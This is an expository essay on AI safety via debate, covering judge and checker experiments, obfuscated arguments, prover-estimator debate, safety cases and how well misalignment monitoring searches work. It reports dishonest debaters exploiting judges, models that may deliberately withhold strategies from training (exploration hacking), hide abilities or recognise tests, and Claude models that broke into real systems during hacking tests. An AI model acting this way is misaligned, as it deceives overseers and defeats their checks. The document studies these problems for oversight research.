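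The same experiment included debates between copies of GPT-4, which quoted about a third as much text per round as the human debaters. More than a third of that text repeated earlier quotes. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of GPT-4 consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that quotes account for much of debate's advantage, but GPT-4 was also worse than the human debaters at answering its opponent's points, which could explain the result just as well.

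*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses questions from the same collection, describes hidden-source debates as forcing the judge to decide only on the quality of the arguments. That description fits a debate in which the judge sees no genuine material from the source. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than better checking.

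### Three invented continents

A smaller experiment from 2026 removed the quotes. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, histories and unresolved problems. The experimenter then wrote 106 questions about them with the model's help. Each question required the debaters to combine several facts and came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy.

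Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (70B), debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Both copies had the full description, and each made one statement in each of three rounds. The judge read only the transcript. It was either the same 70B model or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (8B).

The judge could also put a fixed number of factual questions to another copy of the larger model, which had the description. It could ask whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter varied the number of questions and recorded how often the dishonest debater won:

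| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With no access to the facts, the larger judge was wrong in 6 of 318 debates. It was wrong in 28 with one question and 30 with two. The smaller judge made 59 errors with no access, 68 with one question and 83 with two. Chance could easily explain the smaller judge's increase from 59 to 68, but probably not the larger judge's increase from 6 to 28.

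The perfect score with 20 questions is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 39 debates. A dishonest debater with a true win rate of 7% would still lose all 39 about 6% of the time, so this experiment can't show whether 20 questions are better than none.

### Why a few questions did harm

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them, and found two kinds of mistake.

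In the first, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker called it false. One judge asked whether the text said that a party called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which undermined the honest debater. Errors of this kind made up about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

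In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checker confirmed the statement, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the debater's conclusion. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this kind.

Both mistakes come from giving the checker's answer too much weight. Suppose a judge is 98% sure which debater is honest, or 49 to 1, and the checker then rejects one of that debater's statements. If the checker rejects one in ten statements by honest debaters and half of those by dishonest ones, a rejection is five times as likely if the judge has the wrong debater. The odds fall to 9.8 to 1, so the judge should still be about 91% sure. A judge who changes sides has treated the checker as infallible. Confirmation of the irrelevant truth should not change the judge's confidence at all, since the checker would confirm it whichever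 answer was right.

It also matters who chooses what to check. In the 2018 game, the debaters lead the judge to the decisive fact. In the experiments with stories, the debaters, who knew which lines mattered, chose the quotes. The judge of the fictional worlds had to pick a few assertions to check from six statements about a place it knew nothing about. Letting the debaters choose the question, after agreeing what each answer would mean, might prevent most irrelevant checks. It would not make the checker more accurate, but the honest debater could avoid careless wording such as "without dispute".

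### Did the argument suffice, or was the liar weak?

In the debates with a 1.9% error rate, the liars probably did not lie as well as their opponents told the truth. The log example, in which the judge learns nothing from two debaters who can say anything, assumes that the liar does. The low error rate therefore probably doesn't contradict that example, or show that argument is enough when the judge has no access to the facts.

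The experimenter published one exchange from the blockade question. According to the description, the blockade forced the Compact to develop iron smelting, its iron output eventually exceeded its earlier bronze output, and the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted that iron output had overtaken bronze and that the Confederacy had lost revenue, arguing only that iron was an inferior metal and that the loss was temporary. With the main facts agreed, the judge could work out which answer they supported. A more determined liar would have said that the smelters failed and that toll revenue rose, and the judge would have had no way to check. The other debates may have been different, but this one shows how a judge can do well without the source when the dishonest debater concedes the main facts.

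Other evidence suggests that language models of this period were bad at arguing for false answers. In the New York experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, because its arguments were bad, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. In a small trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, debaters defending wrong answers in mathematics and physics sometimes admitted the mistake and suggested working out the right answer together. Developers train these models to be truthful, and an instruction to argue for a false answer does not fully undo that training.

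The questions may also have been easier than they looked. Khan and colleagues measured how often a judge guesses right from the question and the two possible answers alone, and language models did so 48% of the time. No such figure was reported for the experiment with fictional worlds. If its correct answers tended to sound more specific or natural, the judge could have picked many of them without reading the debate.

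Without any questions, the 8B judge made ten times as many errors as the 70B judge, so the transcripts did contain useful clues that the smaller judge missed. The experimenter left open whether the 70B model was too small to construct convincing false arguments. The 1.9% is hard to read as proof that argument replaces evidence, because the liar concedes the evidence in the one published sample.

### When the judge already has an opinion

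If the speeches carry little information, the verdict depends mostly on what the judge believed beforehand. Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the plot, but judges of real disputes often already have an opinion about the subject.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o received relevant sources and argued from them with citations. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

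Debate's advantage came mostly from keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time. For skeptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

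The judges remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured the accuracy of their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is much worse.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden document. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still a modest result, since random guessing would score 50%. Consultancy did not help. When the researchers combined the verdicts of groups of people in a weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3%.

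AI judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Rahman and colleagues had found that AI judges reached 78.5% when they imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and 69.8% when they didn't. But the claims in that study came from published research on COVID-19, some of which the models may have read in training, whereas they would not have read a company's private server log.

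Presentation can also sway a judge who hasn't seen the source. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or fix the reader's attention on an early piece of information. The 369 human judges, who had not read the stories, moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose arguments had been rewritten.

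Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none of them the other way, so the figure probably overstates the effect of a randomly chosen trick. However, training selects arguments in much the same way, by keeping whatever persuades a judge. The debaters also stayed within the facts, so the experiment does not show how much further a judge would move if a debater made up a witness.

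### An experiment that could settle the question

People who trust rules of argument expect an invented account to remain harder to defend than a true one, even when the liar has been trained. Those who think a judge who sees only answers can never reach private data expect training to remove whatever gives the liar away.

A good test would train both debaters on the judge's verdicts, let both invent freely, and give neither any way to verify a quote. The experimenter could write 1,000 pairs of server logs that are identical except that only one log in each pair contains the entry that shows a leak. One debater would always argue that there was a leak, and the other that there was none. Because half the logs show a leak, a judge who learns nothing from the debates would be right 50% of the time. The judge couldn't guess the answer from the question, which removes the doubt about the fictional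 worlds.

The most important result would be how accuracy changes as training continues. A fall toward 50% would suggest that the error rate in the fictional worlds was low because the liar was weak. If accuracy settled at 60%, and was the same on both kinds of log, a verdict of "leak" would be 1.5 times as likely when there was a leak as when there wasn't. A judge who began with a 20% chance of a leak should then raise it only to 27%. A verdict at 90% accuracy would be useful, because the ratio would be 9 and the chance would rise to 69%.

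Repeating the test with verified quotes would show how much of debate's success depends on them. The experiment would also need a judge that keeps learning, because a fixed judge might fail only because it doesn't notice the liar's new habits. Results from debate training so far give reason for caution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews earlier work in which debaters were trained on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, even though a judge in mathematics can at least check a step, which the judge in the log experiment could not do.

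### Sending in someone who is allowed to look

If the two sides cannot convey private evidence to the judge through argument, a trusted person can examine the evidence and report back, as a court does when it inspects a document in private. In December 2026, the public had to rely on this arrangement for a discovery about the cryptography that protects the internet.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a December 2 warning from three US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in use. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was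 no immediate threat, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods. The newer post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses, and both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

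Like a judge who cannot open the log, the public could not check the discovery. But it did not have to rely on the companies' word alone, because a government agency had confirmed the finding. That was enough for an organization to decide to move to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, although it might want to know which systems to move first.

The arrangement still depends on how independent the inspector is. The British agency received the finding from the American government, which had received it from the companies. The agency also had a use for the discovery, which Whitehouse said should end any idea that the British deadlines for new encryption were optional. These facts don't make the confirmation doubtful, but the three endorsements would be stronger evidence if each came from a separate investigation.

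A body outside government might add some independence. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* on November 29 that researchers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such advances. The group lists 21 cryptographers and offers to review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. A company could show such a group its methods and let it publish only a verdict.

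The inspector also needs a way to check what it sees. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts two kinds of attack. If an attack recovers secret keys in a few hours, anyone with the code can check it by running it. An attack that only makes a cipher faster to break is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

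For the first kind, a skeptic might not need the code. The skeptic could make a new key, keep the secret half, and ask the company to forge a signature for that key. A successful forgery would show that the attack works and reveal nothing about the method. The skeptic can't test the server log this way, because knowing what happened at 02:14 doesn't let anyone do anything new that they could demonstrate.

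In March 2026, Google tried to prove a claim about a secret quantum algorithm without having an inspector examine it. It published a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince others that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. The algorithm could break a common type of encryption with 1,175 error-protected quantum bits, less than a twentieth of earlier estimates. But Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan found that the first version of the proof could also prove false claims, including that the algorithm could work with none of the logical operations it needs. Google corrected the proof in April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

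Using an inspector in AI debates would raise two practical problems, the first of which is deciding what to ask it. The checker in the fictional worlds was a kind of inspector with full access to the source, and its answers made the verdicts worse. In the log case, asking "Did the agent behave properly?" would risk the same result. But asking "Is there an entry at 02:14 that sends a file to an outside address?" would settle the dispute if both debaters had already agreed that the answer would decide it.

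The second problem is how often to inspect the logs. Suppose a successful lie earns a debater 1 point, the truth would have earned nothing, and an inspector opens a random share c of the logs. Lying scores worse on average than telling the truth only if the penalty for a discovered lie is greater than (1 − c)/c points. If the inspector opens one log in 50, the penalty must be more than 49 points. At one in 1,000, it must be more than 999, and a model that told 1,000 lies in training would still have a 37% chance of never being caught and so learning that lying earns points.

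## Negative existence claims: when does a failed search count as evidence?

A trusted inspector can report the contents of one log entry, but to confirm that the log contains no leak of any kind, the inspector has to read the whole log and be able to recognize a leak in any form. Even when nobody is hiding anything, a judge with a program's complete source code may still be unable to tell whether it has a flaw.

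One example is enough to refute a claim that something doesn't exist, as with the conference schedule that might contain a conflict. If one input crashes a program, the claim that no input crashes it is false, but a million inputs that cause no crash don't prove the claim if others remain untried.

An honest debater is at a disadvantage on either side of a dispute over whether code has a flaw. If it has one, the honest debater has to find it, while the opponent only has to keep denying it. If the code is sound, the honest debater has to disprove flaws the opponent made up. The opponent can allege a flaw in one line after another, and explaining why a line is safe usually takes longer than alleging that it isn't. The opponent can also say that a program this long must have a flaw somewhere, which gives the honest debater nothing specific to answer.

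A rule that helps one of these honest debaters hurts the other. If the judge requires the critic to prove a flaw, a liar can defend flawed code whenever the flaw is hard to find. If the judge lets the critic win on a general suspicion, nobody can successfully defend sound code.

### When one side has to reveal every fact

Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model of debate, "feature debate", represents the world as a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function of those features. Both debaters see the entire list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features to the judge, for N turns each. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the features, updates on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an expected value for the function. The debater whose answer is closer to that value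 wins.

Suppose the function equals 1 only if all of the first K features equal 1. For example, the claim might be that all 20 parts of a program are sound, with each feature recording whether one part is sound. If the claim is true, the honest debater needs 20 turns to prove it, because the opponent can spend every turn revealing irrelevant features.

In Kovařík and Carey's version, each feature is as likely to be 0 as 1. If the honest debater has only ten turns, ten parts remain unrevealed, and the judge puts the chance that the program is sound at 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Real programmers get a part right more than half the time. If a program had 100 parts, each 99% likely to be sound, the judge would put the chance that the whole program is sound at 37% to start with, 61% after the honest debater had revealed 50 parts, and 90% only after 90 parts.

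The general result is that debate finds the truth if the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns. If it depends on one more, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

Part of the honest debater's trouble comes from a simplification in the model: the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. Both debaters can see every part, so an opponent who could point to an unsound part would reveal it and win in one turn. A judge who took this into account would treat ten irrelevant remarks from the opponent as proof that all 20 parts are sound. Real critics cannot see every part, so their failure to point out a flaw is weaker evidence that none exists.

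The model also covers an honest debater who has to answer false alarms. Debaters in the model can't lie, but a dishonest one can reveal a true fact that looks like a flaw, such as a function that never checks the length of its input. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show that an earlier function already checked the length. Some alarms take several turns to answer. If each takes three turns and the honest debater has ten, the fourth alarm will still look like a flaw when the debate ends.

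Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate has gone wrong by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the result changes much, the debate is probably far from the truth. This test would miss the program with 20 parts, because the order doesn't affect what the judge sees. Whoever speaks first, the honest debater reveals ten sound parts and the opponent reveals nothing useful, so the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion.

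### How much a failed search shows

Bayes' rule says how much the judge should learn when a critic looks for a flaw and finds none. Let P be the chance beforehand that a flaw exists, and let s be the power of the search, meaning the chance that it would have found a flaw if there were one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(flaw, given that the search found nothing) = (1 − s) × P ÷ [(1 − s) × P + (1 − P)].

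| Power of the search | Chance of a flaw afterwards, from 50% | Chance of a flaw afterwards, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If the flaw is as likely to exist as not before the search, a failed search with 90% power leaves a 9% chance that it exists, while one with 20% power leaves a 44% chance. The critic reports finding nothing in both cases. The right-hand column better fits a large, untested program, where even a very good search leaves the question open.

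The debaters will therefore argue about s. The programmer will say that a competent critic spent all night on the code and would have found any flaw. The critic will say that such flaws often escape notice for years. A judge who can't do the search may also be unable to tell a thorough one from a careless one. A claim that a data set contains no pattern raises the same difficulty, and also the question of how much data the searcher had.

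Repeating the search helps if the attempts are independent. If a flaw exists and each of ten independent searches has a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Ten copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so their combined chance of finding it may be little better than 20%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that was initially incomplete. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic realized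 that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again gives some idea of how much the search catches, but four cases are very few. A search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four 41% of the time, and one that catches only half would find them all 6% of the time. The four may also be unusually easy to find, since earlier scans had already found them. The search would miss any incident that left none of the signs its first stage looked for. The wider search is still much better evidence than the first one, because it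 covered many kinds of transcripts that nobody had suspected.

### A flaw that both debaters know about and neither can find

A debater who presents a long argument also makes a negative existence claim, because an argument is sound only if it contains no flawed step. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this. They called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument has a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

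Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a quick test shows that the number can be split into smaller factors without revealing what they are. The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has such factors. The honest debater runs the test and gives a proof that the test is always right when it reports a number as composite. The liar picks some number X and argues in two steps:

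1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one step is false. An honest debater who could always identify the false step, even as the liar divided each range further, could factor RSA-2048. Since it can't factor the number, it can say only that some step must be wrong. The liar can likewise say that some step of the honest debater's proof must be wrong, without saying which. Any step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but a step covering one of the liar's small ranges will almost certainly be correct too, because the range is so unlikely to contain a factor.

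The honest debater might still win this debate by arguing about how likely each search was to succeed. Mathematicians can check the proof of the test line by line, so if the proof had a mistake, somebody would probably have found it. But nobody knows a practical way to search for the factors, so failing to find them is little evidence that there are none. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, for roughly this reason.

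They were more worried by the physics puzzles, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked much alike. As far as they could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had been studying. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The liar uses the subclaim to support the answer, then repeats this many times. If the answer is false, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The liar can then argue from several false premises without knowing which ones they are.

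Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One honest argument about icebergs had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. If an argument has 60 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the chance that all 60 are right is only about 55%.

An obfuscated argument succeeds when the honest debater can't persuade the judge that a flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find. Such a flaw might have been hard to find, or the debater might not know how hard it would be to find. In the hardest case, the debater knows that the argument would be easy to check, but only from long experience that it can't put into words. The judge then lacks the ability to search for flaws, even if it can read every step of both arguments.

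This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. The earlier theoretical results, which reached PSPACE and then NEXP, assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where one party can write out a full proof and the judge can check it with the help of random choices. If the debaters can write everything out and have a model check each step, a second debater adds little.

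### Letting the critic say "somewhere"

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, Alice, is the prover, and the second, Bob, is the estimator.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims that together would establish her answer.
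3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They then divide that subclaim in the same way.
5. At the bottom, human judgment decides whether the last small subclaim is true. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong one.

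In the earlier rounds, Bob's later estimates take the place of human judgment, so Alice also gains by finding inconsistencies between them.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true. This is the answer the honest debater wanted to give about RSA-2048. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. But if all ten are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 whichever she picks.

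The main theorem shows that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim beats any Bob, provided that her argument meets a stability condition. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward down without using vastly more computing power than she does. Bob does this by practicing against Alice until she can no longer tell his probabilities from the truth. The computing power Bob needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, because he has to consider every combination. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

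An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of switching between true and false, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures the argument's fragility. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

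A claim that nothing is wrong anywhere is much more fragile. If ten parts must all be sound and one part chosen at random fails, each part has only a 10% chance of failing, but the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ is 10, and in general it equals the number of parts. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Bob needs more computing power to keep a dishonest Alice below a smaller reward, and for a plain list of parts that must all be sound, the theorem does not guarantee that he needs less than he would to check every part.

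Alice may be able to find a more stable argument for the same claim. For a code change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she provide tests that overlap enough to show that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. If she can't find a stable argument, she loses even when her claim is true, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false claim supported by the same kind of argument.

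The first version of the proof, from 2025, contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

### The place of this protocol in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched a debate-based safety case for an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data center with no outside connection. The agent might work for 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then send out something like a research paper.

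The sketch depends on four claims: (1) training has taught the debaters to play close to their best strategies; (2) when they play this way, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; (3) that fraction does not grow once the system is in use; and (4) mistakes at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. It is meant to give nearly the same answers as a process too long to carry out, in which the debaters write out every argument and counterargument and human judges settle all of them.

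The small differences from that ideal process are harmless only if the arguments are stable, and UK AISI left the space for evidence of stability blank. Without stability, the protocol should still be safe but may fail to give an answer. The estimator also has no protection against a prover who changes the meaning of a word from one subclaim to another. Cross-examination was designed to prevent this.

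Several supporting claims in the sketch are negative existence claims. One is that the researchers have found every important way the ideal process could go wrong, and the proposed evidence is that people have tried hard enough to find others. Another is that the debaters are not exploration hacking, which means deliberately not trying strategies that training would reward. For example, a model might never try a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. A critic has a search power near zero for the flaws it chooses to ignore, however capable it is.

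UK AISI suggests testing for this by keeping Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward does not fall much, Bob had probably not overlooked any important counterarguments. But the result would be the same if Bob kept holding back during the extra training, so the test needs a way to make Bob explore. UK AISI knew of no reliable way to guarantee this and said that the overall argument was not strong with existing techniques.

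### Replacing the search with a proof

Some negative claims can be proved, and then the power of the search doesn't matter. Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crashes it. An input of only 16 bytes can take about 3 × 10³⁸ values. A machine that tried a million every second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹³, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a crash that only a few inputs cause, unless the fuzzer is good at choosing which inputs to try.

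Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that nobody had noticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 programs that people had written for fuzzing and show that each will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

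A computer program checks every step of such a proof, so the judge doesn't need to trust Claude or estimate how hard it searched. This also removes both disadvantages of honesty. The party who claims that no input causes a crash can prove it, and a critic who alleges that some input does has to find a mistake in a proof the checker has accepted.

Category Labs, which is verifying the software of the Monad blockchain, reports that an attempt to prove one component's code correct exposed a fault that Claude had missed when searching for faults in an ordinary review. The same work showed that proving a design correct does not rule out faults in the program, because the program engineers write can differ from the design.

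A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't rule out a fault in a real chip. They show that the tested parts of a library won't crash, but not that the library gives the right answers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specializes in formal verification. Cryspen answered in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verification can eliminate entire classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that testers can concentrate on the unverified parts. A buyer who hears only that a library is "verified" may think all of it has been verified.

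A judge therefore still has to check that the debaters have described the theorem correctly. This is usually much easier than searching for flaws, but it requires somebody to define exactly what counts as a flaw. People can do this for a crash, but nobody has yet written a definition of "this model has no hidden intention to cause harm" that a proof checker could use.

### When outsiders can't see how good the search was

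Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim of that harder kind. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have undiscovered severe misalignment that shows up in most situations. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its misalignment tests. The first three are reasons to think that P in Bayes' rule was low before the tests. The fourth is a failed search, and its value depends on s.

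Suppose the first three reasons left a 20% chance of hidden misalignment. If the tests would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%. The report lists several limitations that would make the tests less likely to catch misalignment. Models might hide their abilities better or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some forms of misalignment might be harder to find than expected.

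Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them, in which case they would pass whether or not they were safe.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

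The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic removed from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore probably have overestimated s, and careful reasoning about the published text would not have corrected the mistake. The reviewers also relied entirely on the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they judged Anthropic's search from its description and did not repeat it.

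The people who run a monitoring system can also miss a gap in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. If a filter is not working, a lack of alarms is not evidence that there was nothing to catch.

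Giving inspectors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with much greater access than the October review had. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on the removed evidence.

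A company could give outsiders an estimate of s without publishing its methods. An inspector could plant examples of misbehavior among ordinary transcripts, without telling the monitoring team which ones, and publish the share the monitors caught. If they caught 18 of 20, readers would at least know that the search worked on examples of that kind. But the inspector would have to invent the examples, and a capable model might misbehave in ways the inspector had not thought of.

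## Statistical claims: how much data must the judge hold?

If monitors miss two of 20 planted examples, they don't catch everything, but they may still catch 90%, because at that rate they would miss two in 20 on average.

Suppose a company claims that its diagnostic software is right in 87% of cases, but the true figure is 80%. If a critic shows the judge a wrong diagnosis, the company can answer that it already admits to 13 mistakes in every 100 cases. A mistake in a case the judge drew at random would be weak evidence against the claim, because it is about 1.5 times as likely (0.20/0.13) if the software is right 80% of the time as if it is right 87% of the time. A correct diagnosis would slightly favor the claim. The judge needs many randomly drawn cases to support a verdict.

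### How many records a rate takes

A common standard gives the judge a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, whether because the sample looks too good or too bad, and an 80% chance of rejecting a false one. If the claimed rate is p and the true rate is q, the number of records needed is about

n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)².

For 87% and 80%, this gives a sample size of 202. If the company's claim is true, a sample of 200 would contain about 174 correct diagnoses, and the judge should reject the claim if there are 164 or fewer.

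| True rate, when the claim is 87% | Records the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 67% | 28 |
| 77% | 103 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 2,300 |
| 86% | about 9,000 |

Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many records. The total number of patients hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The records must be trusted samples, meaning they were drawn at random and the claimant could not choose or alter them. Cases that the debaters pick cannot replace them. If the company has 10,000 cases on file, the critic can find 2,000 mistakes among them if the true rate is 80%, and 1,300 if it is 87%. The critic could show the judge 20 mistakes at either rate, so those mistakes don't help the judge decide which rate is right. Neither do 500 successes that the company picks. The critic could refute a claim about this particular file by producing 1,301 genuine mistakes, or by the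 halving method if the judge may look up the last record.

### Proofs about data the verifier has barely seen

Drawing records often takes a lot of time or money, so computer scientists have asked whether someone who already has all the data can help. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of interactive proofs about distributions. A distribution lists the possible values and how often each occurs. An untrusted prover knows the whole distribution, while the verifier can draw a few records at random and question the prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier at least two thirds of the time when the claim is true, and no prover may do so more than a third of the time when the claim is far from true. Repeating the procedure can make both kinds of error rarer.

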